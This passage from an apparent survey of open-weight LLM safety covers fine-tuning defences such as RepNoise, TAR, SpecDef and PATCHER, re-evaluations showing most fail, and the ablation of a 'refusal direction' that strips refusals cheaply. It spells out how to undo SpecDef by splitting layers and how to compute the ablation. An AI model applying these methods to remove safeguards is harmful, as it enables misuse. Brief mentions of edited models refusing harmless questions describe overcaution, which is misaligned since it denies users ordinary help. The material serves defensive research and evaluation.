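The theorem requires that safety depend on a small number of directions, that harmless updates miss those directions at first, and that the training path then bend towards them. The main version also assumes that the released model is already optimal for safety, though Springer and colleagues say that weaker conditions are enough. The result doesn't cover tasks for which γ is zero, or training that has moved far from the starting point. Attacks that use harmful examples can be explained without the theorem,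 because they can push the model along the sensitive directions from the first step.

Guo and colleagues also found that safety is concentrated in few directions, but their measurements don't fit the idea that the model is sharply sensitive from the start. Safety training reduced the curvature they measured about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, the curvature rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for a science task.

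The rise in curvature may be partly a symptom of the model becoming less likely to refuse. Guo and colleagues estimated curvature from gradients of the model's probability of refusing. Those gradients are naturally small when a model is almost certain to refuse, and would grow as refusals became less likely, whatever the cause. A separate experiment gives better evidence that the late layers matter. The researchers swapped activations between the safe and fine-tuned models and found that the last layer had the most influence over whether the model refused.

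### Curvature and learning rate

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) treat resistance to fine-tuning as the number of steps an attack needs. That number depends partly on the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and on the curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes.

Suppose the loss is a bowl with its lowest point at x = 0 and curvature L. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives:

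new x = (1 − ηL)x

On a quadratic loss, if the learning rate η times the curvature L is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and training breaks down. Suppose the loss has a steep direction with curvature 100 and a shallow one with curvature 1, and the attacker needs to move along the shallow one. Because of the steep direction, the attacker must keep the learning rate below 0.02 for training to be stable. At a rate of 0.01, they cover 1% of the remaining distance per step and need 69 steps to get halfway. Without the steep direction, they could use a rate of 1 and reach the minimum in one step.

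Rosati and colleagues draw on standard results for more general losses. For a smooth bowl-shaped loss and the best method of this kind, the number of steps k that is sure to be enough is:

k ≥ √(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, θ* the weights the attacker wants to reach, and ε the error they will accept. A hundredfold increase in L raises this number about tenfold. Without the assumption of a bowl shape, the corresponding result for ordinary gradient descent grows with L². Both results describe the attacker's worst case, so the attacker may well finish sooner.

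The learning rate made a large difference in relearning attacks on versions of Llama 3. The attacks used five learning rates, the highest 30 times the lowest. Each run stopped when the WMDP-Bio score passed 0.60 or the run reached the step limit, and the results are averages of three runs.

| Model | Starting score | Steps at lowest rate (final score) | Steps at highest rate (final score) |
|---|---|---|---|
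| No added defence | 0.48 | 93 (0.61) | 10 (0.61) |
| Representation rerouting | 0.25 | 300 (0.60) | 23 (0.64) |
| RMU | 0.26 | 510 (0.56) | 23 (0.65) |
| RepNoise | 0.33 | 510 (0.47) | 33 (0.65) |
| TAR | 0.29 | 510 (0.31) | 66 (0.62) |

At the lowest learning rate, the models defended with RMU, RepNoise and TAR did not reach the target within 510 steps, so an evaluator who tried only that rate could have called all three defences robust. At the highest rate, the rerouted model needed 23 steps and the undefended model needed 10, so rerouting added about 13 steps to the attack, although the undefended model started much closer to the target. Some of the improvement may come from getting better at the test itself, since the undefended model's score also rose.

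Rosati and colleagues found almost no unusually large values in the weight matrices of the older defences, which therefore don't work by raising curvature. The models behaved as if the defence had put them on a plateau, where the slope is so gentle that small steps achieve little. Sharpening the curvature slightly before the attack cut the number of attack steps needed against RMU from more than 510 to 23, and against RepNoise to 26. The plateau is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why these defences look strong under one learning rate and weak under another. Rosati is also the lead author of RepNoise, so this is partly a negative result about his own earlier method.

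### SpecDef and its limit

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow an attacker. One is to release weights far from any the attacker wants, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The other is to release weights at a point that training can't escape, but such points are rare and hard to find. They therefore chose to raise the curvature deliberately, using a method called SpecDef.

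SpecDef could replace a layer that multiplies its input by 2 with two layers, one that multiplies by 20,000 and another that multiplies by 0.0001. The output is the same, but if training changes the 0.0001 by 0.001, the output changes by 20 times the input. In a real model, SpecDef applies this to the directions that a weight matrix stretches most. The amounts of stretching are called singular values, and the SpecDef paper proves that raising them can force the curvature up, provided the surrounding layers line up suitably with the stretched directions.

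With a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate in the table. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success because it leaves the attacker with a useless model. Before any attack, the defence changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point. Three optimisers designed to cope with high curvature didn't get round the defence at high multipliers.

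SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people download open models. A multiplier that is too small can help an attacker. In one test on harmful requests, an undefended model took 293 steps to pass the target, while a model with a multiplier of 1,000 took 33, though at least one of its three runs broke down.

An attacker who notices the added layers can simply multiply each pair back together. Rosati and colleagues didn't try to hide them, because they also prove that a more general attack works. If M is the largest singular value in a network of n layers, splitting each layer into k layers can reduce the largest value to:

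M^(1/k)

Splitting each of n layers into k adds at most (k − 1)n layers. If the multiplier M is a million, splitting each layer into three reduces it to 100. If M were a trillion, the attacker would need six layers instead of three to reach 100. In a test on one protected layer with a multiplier of a million, adding one layer was not enough, but adding two let the attack reach 0.60 in 100 steps.

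On a small model with every layer protected, reversing the strongest version made the model about ten times larger, raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and increased the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases would deter a casual user but not a determined one.

The attack theorem covers a simple chain of layers and extends to common architectures under further conditions. A companion theorem shows that if inputs are bounded and the functions between layers don't amplify signals much, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so any defence that relies on unlimited curvature is open to the same attack. These results don't rule out defences that work in some other way, or the use of SpecDef to protect against accidents, such as a customer unintentionally weakening a model's refusals.

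### Removing information does not guarantee slow relearning

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing hidden knowledge can't by itself guarantee slow recovery, even if its presence makes recovery fast. Their argument starts from the fact that different weights can compute exactly the same outputs.

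Take a model whose output is a·b·x. It behaves identically with a = b = 1 and with a = 10, b = 0.1, since the product is 1 in both cases. Suppose the attacker wants a larger product, and the loss falls by 1 for every unit the product rises. The gradient step for a is then proportional to b, and the step for b to a. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step gives:

| Start | After one step | Rise in the product |
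|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1.001, b = 1.001 | 0.002 |
| a = 10, b = 0.1 | a = 10.0001, b = 0.11 | 0.100 |

To first order, one step raises the product by the learning rate times (a² + b²). That sum is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so the same step moves the product about 50 times as far in the second model, even though the two models' outputs were identical before it.

Both versions also contain the same information. A guarantee based only on information would have to set the same minimum number of steps for both, so that minimum can't be higher than the number the faster one needs. The theorem requires that the change leave the model's outputs exactly the same. The formula for the change in speed assumes plain gradient descent on the affected weights, and other optimisers behave differently. For example, Adam's first step moves every weight by about the same amount,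 so it would move the product only about five times as far in the second case.

Attention layers in language models can be rescaled in a similar way, since multiplying one set of weights by a constant and dividing another by it leaves the output unchanged. Rosati and colleagues rescaled BERT-Tiny, a two-layer model that they had trained to forget two categories of news. The rescaled model relearned them in 25 steps instead of 280. This was a single run on a very small model, but the team found a similar effect in larger models trained on filtered data.

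Removing all the information does not make every version of a model slow to fine-tune, and the theorem would matter less if it did. The team showed this with a model whose output is a·x, where a = 0 and x is either 1 or −1. The correct answer is x. The output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer, and a can start at zero even if the model has never seen a harmful example. With a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent moves a to 1, and the model is then right every time.

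Fine-tuning can also fail to restore what was unlearned. If the output is a·b·x and both a and b are zero, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes them. Starting from a = 0 and b = 1, the same model learns the task in one step. Both starting points solve the unlearning problem perfectly, since the output is always zero, so the speed of relearning depends on which one the developer's training reaches.

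Recovery time can also vary when the weights still hold all the information about the harmful data. Rosati and colleagues analysed a model with one weight that sees a single harmful example, labelled 1 or −1, among many safe examples labelled 0. If each update moves the weight halfway to the label, the weight ends at 0.5 or −0.5 when the harmful example comes last, and at 0.0625 or −0.0625 when three safe examples follow it. The sign reveals the harmful label in both cases, but an attacker needs three steps to get within 0.1 of that label from the first position and four from the second. This exact result depends on a very simple, noise-free model, and rounding the weight could erase the sign.

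Fast recovery doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. In the BERT-Tiny experiment, a version never trained on the news task learned the two categories in about 75 steps, while the version that had learned and then forgotten them took about 252. General language training had already given the model most of what it needed. Deeb and Roger's test is better evidence of hidden knowledge because the model could not have learned the missing facts from the attack.

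Removal may still slow an attack by raising the starting loss or changing the path that training must follow. But a developer who wants to guarantee slow recovery would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make throughout training, including from every equivalent version of the weights the attacker can easily reach. The theorem applies only to attackers who train the model. Someone who can only send prompts still can't get an answer from a model that contains no information about it.

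## Do defences designed to resist fine-tuning last longer?

Defences designed to resist fine-tuning can hold against attacks that are short or use few harmful examples, but most fail against stronger ones. Two of the best known, RepNoise and TAR, failed when outside researchers reran the designers' own attacks with the training examples in a different order. In 2026 another team attacked six defences on four models, and every defended model ended up more harmful than it was at release. A newer method, PATCHER, trains models against much longer simulated attacks. It did better in its designers' tests, but its advantage shrank when they changed the attack.

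### What each design assumes about the attacker

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen of these defences and finds that their training objectives follow four templates. All four include an alignment loss, which is low when a model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. Each template also adds a component based on an assumption about how the attacker will behave, but attackers are free to behave differently once the weights are public.

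| What the training does | Examples | Attacker it prepares for |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model safe under small disturbances | Vaccine, VAA | Moves the model only a limited distance |
| Removes harmful information | RepNoise | Builds on the representations the model had when the defence was trained |
| Simulates an attack | Booster, TAR | Trains for about as long as the simulation |
| Ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability | SEAM, SDD | Does nothing to protect the model's general ability |

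Huang, Hu and Liu introduced Vaccine in 2024. Harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so Vaccine trains the model to refuse while an adversary disturbs the activations at every layer. The general form of this objective is:

minimise over θ: max L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ), with the maximum taken over all δ in Δ

Here θ is the weights, δ the disturbance, Δ the set of allowed disturbances and L_c the error on ordinary tasks. The formula adds the disturbance to the weights, but Vaccine applies it to the activations, much as latent adversarial training does. The protection covers only disturbances in Δ. If training covered shifts of length up to 2, and each attack step shifted the activations by 0.01 in the same direction, the activations would leave the protected region after 200 steps.

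RepNoise tries to remove the information that an attacker would build on. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, used a loss with three terms:

loss = stability + α × noise − β × ascent

Stability is the model's error on harmless text. Ascent is its error on harmful answers, and training increases this error because of the minus sign. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. Suppose an activation were a single number, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on some lock-opening instructions. Its distance from noise with an average of 0 and the same standard deviation would be 3²/2, or 4.5. Moving the average to 1 would reduce the distance to 0.5. If activations on all harmful texts looked like the same noise, later layers couldn't use them to tell the texts apart.

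RepNoise's noise term made a large difference in the original tests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, then scored their answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The undefended model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, a version trained without the noise term between 0.26 and 0.77, and the version trained with full RepNoise between 0.08 and 0.13. The team also wanted defended models to remain trainable on harmless tasks, a goal later dropped in SpecDef.

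Booster, by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), simulates one training step on harmful examples and penalises the progress that the step makes:

penalty = L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′)

L_h is the model's error on harmful answers, and θ′ is the weights after the simulated step. If the step lowers the error from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4. Training then adjusts the weights to shrink this drop, so the same step might lower the error only to 2.95. But the error's slope may be gentle at those weights and steep a short distance away, which a one-step simulation would not detect.

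Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate longer attacks. TAR starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and repeats these steps:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker would.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become.
3. Estimate how to change the original weights so that the attack would have done less damage.
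4. Make that change while keeping the model's behaviour and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

The objective is:

minimise over θ: λ_TR × average L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

L_TR measures the damage after the attack, and L_retain measures the damage to ordinary abilities. Step 3 is approximate because an exact answer would require tracing each weight's effect through the entire attack. TAR instead treats the attack's change to the weights as fixed.

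The choice of L_TR matters a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to maximise the attacker's error, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker soon recovered. Maximising entropy, which trains the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over the possible next tokens, worked better. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.17, while 25% each gives the maximum, 1.39. The designers assumed an attacker who might fine-tune for 500 steps but would not spend a large fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch.

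SEAM allows the attacker to make progress but tries to make the resulting model useless. *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) describes how it trains the gradients for harmful and ordinary text, g_h and g_b, to point in opposite directions. When an attacker takes a small step with learning rate η, the error on ordinary text changes by about:

−η(g_h · g_b)

With g_h = (3, 4), g_b = (4, 3) and a learning rate of 0.01, the attacker's training step lowers the model's error on ordinary text by 0.24. If SEAM had turned g_b to (−3, −4), the same step would raise the error by 0.25. The paper reports that SEAM worked against a range of fine-tuning attacks, including some adaptive ones. It leaves for future work attacks that pursue a particular harmful task while preserving the model's abilities, which someone who wanted a useful model would probably try.

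### Rerunning the designers' own attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated fine-tuning attacks from the RepNoise and TAR papers on the designers' published models. They used the original code and settings but shuffled the training examples differently each time. RepNoise's code had shuffling turned off, while TAR's had it turned on, but another part of TAR's program seems to have cancelled it.

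They ran each attack five times. In the original RepNoise tests at the two higher learning rates, the undefended model had scored at least 0.72 for harmfulness and the RepNoise model no more than 0.13. In the reruns at those rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended one. The TAR paper had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the reruns, the best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before unlearning.

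The published results fell within the range of the reruns, so the designers had not misreported them, but they had done too few runs to see how much the results varied. If an attack works 30% of the time, a single run has a 70% chance of missing it, while the chance that five runs all miss it is 17%.

Different training software also changed the results. When Qi and colleagues switched to Hugging Face's widely used trainer, the attacks on RepNoise consistently made the model about as harmful as the undefended one. The original attack code had trained the model to predict padding tokens (filler that makes all examples in a batch the same length), which probably weakened the attack. The team also found that 75.3% of the test items appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise, so the original test was weak evidence that the defence worked on new requests.

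TAR's resistance seems to have depended on the attacker's first few training steps. The gradients in those steps were so large that Qi and colleagues suspect the first updates damaged the model. When they raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it later, the attack became much more reliable. SpecDef deliberately makes training unstable, which may have been a side effect of TAR.

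Averaging results across attacks also hid TAR's weakness to LoRA. Tamirisa and colleagues found that LoRA attacks largely broke TAR, but only two of the 28 attacks in the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined used LoRA. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% accuracy and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 27.9%, only slightly better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps in that version, but only hundreds in a revised one.

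Neither defence had removed the information it targeted. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers. Fine-tuning the TAR model on biology text it was meant to retain largely restored its score on hazardous questions. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but over 45% when the researchers put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. The updated model no longer had this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

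Che and colleagues had recovered much less from TAR, but their attacks were far shorter than these 1,000-step ones, and they had trained their own version of the defence. The two results are therefore consistent with TAR delaying an attack without stopping it.

### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning, using four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The defences were Vaccine, Booster, SAM-unlearning, VAA, CTRAP and SDD. SAM-unlearning trains a model to forget harmful answers while its weights are disturbed. VAA also disturbs the weights, and concentrates on the safety examples that the model currently handles worst. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step, then trains the resulting model to output an error token in ordinary conversation. SDD trains a model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text, so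 that undoing this training should damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same 9,000 harmful examples for three complete passes through the data, at three learning rates. This gave 72 runs on defended models. In all 72, the model was more harmful after fine-tuning than at release, and StrongREJECT scores rose by an average of 0.372.

The rises ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, and a rise of 0.022 is hardly a failure, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more useful. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. At the same learning rate, Llama-2 defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393, while its score on general tests improved.

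In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first of the three epochs, over roughly the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. So although the experiment tested longer attacks, its results suggest that many of these defences added little delay.

VAA on Zephyr-7B was the clearest exception, with a harmfulness score that never exceeded 0.069. But the defence had already reduced the model's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, and general ability fell further to 0.378 at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would have little use for the model. CTRAP is meant to destroy general ability, but on Zephyr it let harmfulness rise from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell only from 0.574 to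 0.501.

The defender can also train for longer, but Zloczower and colleagues argue that the defender has to stop before release, while the attacker can examine the finished model and then decide how long to train. This is a good argument against any promise of permanent protection. But the RepNoise paper sets a lower standard, under which a defence succeeds if the attack takes more steps than the attacker's compute budget allows. By that standard, extra training by the defender is worthwhile if it adds enough to the compute an attack needs. The longest attack here was 3,375 steps of LoRA, which takes very little compute compared with training such a model from scratch.

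The study used one set of harmful examples, ran each combination only once, and did not test RepNoise, TAR or SEAM. The argument that protection ends once the weights have moved far enough is plausible for SEAM, but the experiment doesn't test it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that defences applied before release may share a limit, since those trained under disturbances become less effective as the share of harmful data rises.

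### Full-strength and diluted attacks

Besides testing published models, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences for TamperBench: Booster, TAR, SDD, contrastive training, T-Vaccine (a variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers), CTRL (which rewrites the training data) and RSN-Tune (which works on neurons linked to safety). They applied each defence to three models, using the settings recommended in the original papers, and ran the same search over attack settings as before.

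None of the seven defences resisted all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Booster, SDD, contrastive training and RSN-Tune left the average StrongREJECT score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70. CTRL's method may not have caused the loss of ability, because plain fine-tuning on the same mix of data had a similar effect.

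Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack limited to 64 steps and to data with 2% harmful examples. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against this attack, then searched again for attack settings to break the tuned models. Tuned Booster cut the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The tuned version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences scored at least 0.82.

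The result on Qwen3-8B could matter to a company that sells fine-tuning, because a few harmful examples may get through its filters or end up in a customer's data by accident. It is much less relevant to open-weight models, since an attacker there has no reason to dilute the harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and others, which found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted several hundred steps.

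### PATCHER and longer simulations

If a short simulation prepares a model only for short attacks, a longer one might do better. The difficulty is the cost, because TAR runs new simulated attacks for every update to the defended model. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which runs one long attack and reuses the result. In the main experiments, each round has three stages:

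1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps.
2. Subtract the original weights from the copy's weights. The difference, δ, is the attack vector.
3. Train the original for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without δ added to its weights.

The loss in the third stage is:

loss = αL_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α)L_safe(θ)

L_safe is the model's error on safe responses, and α was 0.5. Suppose a model refused whenever one weight was above zero, and the simulated attack lowered that weight by 3. Training might raise the weight to 4, so the model would still refuse after that attack, but not after one that lowered the weight by 5.

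The paper's theory concerns the gap between the gradient that the defender uses and the ideal gradient for resisting the real attack. For small learning rates, this relative error is at most about:

η(M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train))

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ limit how quickly the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits how large the attacker's gradients can be relative to the defender's. If all three constants were 1 and the learning rate were 0.001, the bound for a real attack of 100 steps would be 0.19 with a 10-step simulation and 0.10 with a 100-step one. Using the same attack vector for 50 updates would add only about 0.005. These values support running long simulations less often. But the guarantee weakens against longer attacks, because the first term grows with the length of the real attack even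 when the simulation matches it. The theory also assumes that both attacks use the same data and learning rate.

The main experiment fine-tuned every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on a dataset in which one example in five was harmful. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate was 51.1% after plain refusal training and 20.9% with PATCHER. Booster, Vaccine and TAR did worse than plain refusal training, although the researchers had shortened TAR's training to match the other methods' budgets. On the larger Llama-3-8B, PATCHER reduced the rate from 76.8% to 46.0%.

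The designers also tried attacks aimed at PATCHER's likely weak points:

| Attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B | Success after plain refusal training | Success with PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| Learning rate doubled | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| Learning rate five times as high | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| A different optimiser | 55.7% | 44.9% |
| Preference training, then fine-tuning | 40.7–46.8% | 42.1–44.6% |
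| LoRA, learning rate five times as high | 67.5–73.9% | 61.0–63.3% |

Preference training rewards the model for choosing a harmful answer over a refusal. PATCHER gave no clear advantage against it, probably because its simulated attacks only train the model to imitate harmful answers. Its designers acknowledge that it is weaker against higher learning rates and some optimisers, and suggest simulating a wider range of attacks. PATCHER stayed ahead of the other defences when the model was trained for more steps on the same examples, but a larger set of examples weakened its protection. The main results average five runs, but the paper gives no spread for the adaptive results, so small differences in the table may be chance.

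The size of the improvement depends on the judge, which was Qwen3-Max in the main results. When four other language models judged answers from the main attack, the average success rate was between 13.5% and 21.6% for plain refusal training and between 10.2% and 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER did better with every judge, but it cut the rate by about a quarter with these four, compared with more than half with Qwen3-Max. A human annotator's labels agreed fairly well with Qwen3-Max's, so the other judges may have been too lenient.

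PATCHER also protected against some prompt attacks, although it wasn't trained on them. GCG succeeded on 15.0% of requests against PATCHER and 47.0% against latent adversarial training. Both methods did badly against PAIR, which succeeded on 53.5% of requests against PATCHER and 55.0% against latent adversarial training.

### What a durability test should vary and report

A good test gives the attack the same freedom a real attacker would have. It should vary the order of the examples, the learning rate and its schedule, the optimiser, and the training objective, and it should include both full fine-tuning and LoRA. It should also use well-tested training software, so that a bug in the attack doesn't make the defence look strong. An automated search like the one in TamperBench can cover many of these choices. Researchers should repeat the search for each defended model, because the best settings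 for attacking an undefended model may work poorly on a defended one.

The attack also needs to run for long enough. Zloczower and colleagues cite advice from Carlini and others, in earlier work on adversarial attacks, to check that doubling the number of steps does not raise the success rate. If it does, the test stopped too soon. The attacker should also get a larger number of distinct examples, since repeating the same ones may be less effective.

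Results should include both the worst and the average outcome across all these attempts. They should also include measurements of harmfulness and general ability throughout the attack, for both the defended model and an undefended one. If the defended model reaches a StrongREJECT score of 0.5 after 600 steps and the undefended model reaches it after 500, the defence has added only 100 steps. The tests of general ability should be ones the designers did not use to tune the defence. Using several judges, with some human checking, would show whether the result depends on who scores the answers.

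To support a claim of unlearning, researchers should also ask the questions in several formats and repeat them after fine-tuning the model on unrelated text. Because directional ablation involves no training, they need to test it separately, including on TAR and SEAM.

Designers who can't cover all of this can make a narrower claim. Qi and colleagues point to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B would be that it kept the StrongREJECT score below 0.1 during LoRA attacks of up to 64 steps using data that was 2% harmful.

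## Can refusals be removed without any fine-tuning?

An attacker who holds the weights can remove most of a chat model's refusals without training it. In 2024 researchers found, in each of 13 models, one direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing that direction takes a few hundred prompts and simple arithmetic, and the method also works on some models hardened against fine-tuning. Several newer defences survive the loss of one direction, but the strongest weaken badly when the attacker measures the defended model again and removes more directions.

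### One direction that controls refusals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Scaled to length 1, it is the refusal direction, r. Directional ablation removes the part of each activation that lies along r:

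h′ = h − r(r · h)

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 5) on harmful requests and (2, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector r is (0.6, 0.8). At the harmful average, r · h is 3 + 4 = 7, and ablation gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). At the harmless average, r · h is 2, and ablation gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is also (0.8, −0.6). Ablation therefore removes the average difference between the two groups, although in a real model individual requests still differ in thousands of other dimensions.

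The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before ablation and far fewer afterwards. Adding the difference made them refuse more often. This matches the example, where adding (3, 4) to the harmless average gives the harmful one. After the difference was added, a Gemma model asked for three health benefits of yoga declined, saying yoga could be dangerous.

An attacker can apply ablation while the model runs or build it permanently into the weights, with the same result. Unlike most fine-tuning attacks, it requires no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that ablating a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 in computing. The edit also did little damage, lowering Llama-3-70B's MMLU score from 79.9% to 79.8%. The one consistent loss was on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where the same model's score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

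The attack's success sometimes depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. The edited Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. Anyone running a downloaded model can leave the system prompt out, so the higher figure is the relevant one here.

### Where refusal resides

These experiments show that the model's refusals depend on r, but not that refusal resides there, since removing r could disable a mechanism located elsewhere. It is also unclear what r represents, because a difference of averages can mix the separate harmfulness and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues later found. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", and describe their work as an existence proof.

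Later work found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of averages to search for directions that cause refusals when added, and that can be removed to stop refusals without changing much else. In every model they tested, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. A cone here is every direction you can get by mixing a few perpendicular ones in positive amounts. Directions from cones with more dimensions worked less reliably, especially in small models.

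Removing one direction can change how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers, because the layers' transformations don't keep the two separate. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that removing the others didn't affect. They found several, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than removing the direction found by averaging.

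*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and found a different direction for each, with cosine similarities between directions typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of these directions produced about the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, but ablation left other components of refusal in place.

Having several refusal directions makes a model safer only if it still refuses after one is removed. If removing any one of them stops refusals, the attacker has more directions to choose from. The cones look closer to this second case, while the independent directions may provide some backup, since removing more of them had a larger effect.

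### Ablation against models hardened to resist fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM defend a model against harmful fine-tuning, but ablation involves no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, trained their own versions of both defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then applied ablation. The table gives success rates before and after ablation.

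| Source of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% or 77% |

To measure success after ablation, Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited variants of each model and counted a request as a success if any variant gave a harmful answer. If each variant had an independent 3% chance of doing so, the combined success rate would be about 95%. An attacker with the weights can run all 96 variants, but the success rates before ablation come from a single attempt, so comparing the two exaggerates the effect of the edit itself.

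A fairer comparison uses a single ablation variant, chosen on separate requests. On BeaverTails, that variant succeeded on 58% of requests against SEAM and 6% against TAR. SEAM is therefore clearly vulnerable to ablation, while most of TAR's rise from 5% to 26% seems to come from the extra attempts.

TAR's results on the other two sets are inconsistent. The paper's main table gives 33% on HarmBench, but two other tables give 77% for what should be the same search. The higher figure is more plausible, because five random variants averaged 52%, and the best of all 96 must do at least that well. In another experiment, with a different judge, ablation succeeded on 83% of BeaverTails requests against TAR and 98% against SEAM. TAR seems to resist ablation better than SEAM, but how much better depends heavily on the test.

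This resistance came with a large loss of ability. The TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 63.0% for SEAM and 68.0% for the undefended model. It also refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1% for the undefended model. A weaker model is less able to write a convincing harmful answer, which may account for some of TAR's apparent resistance.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

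ReFAT makes the model practise refusing while part of its refusal signal is missing. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, got the idea from studying four kinds of jailbreak prompt. All four shifted activations away from the refusal direction, and resetting the activations along that direction to their usual value for harmful requests stopped nearly all of the attacks. ReFAT's loss is:

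loss = p × L(refusal, direction removed) + (1 − p) × L(refusal) + L(helpful answer)

L is the model's error on the desired answer, and p is the probability of removing the direction from a harmful request. The first term trains the model to refuse the door question without relying on that direction. The direction moves as the weights change, so Yu and colleagues recalculated it every four training steps. Recalculating it takes much less computation than the search that latent adversarial training requires.

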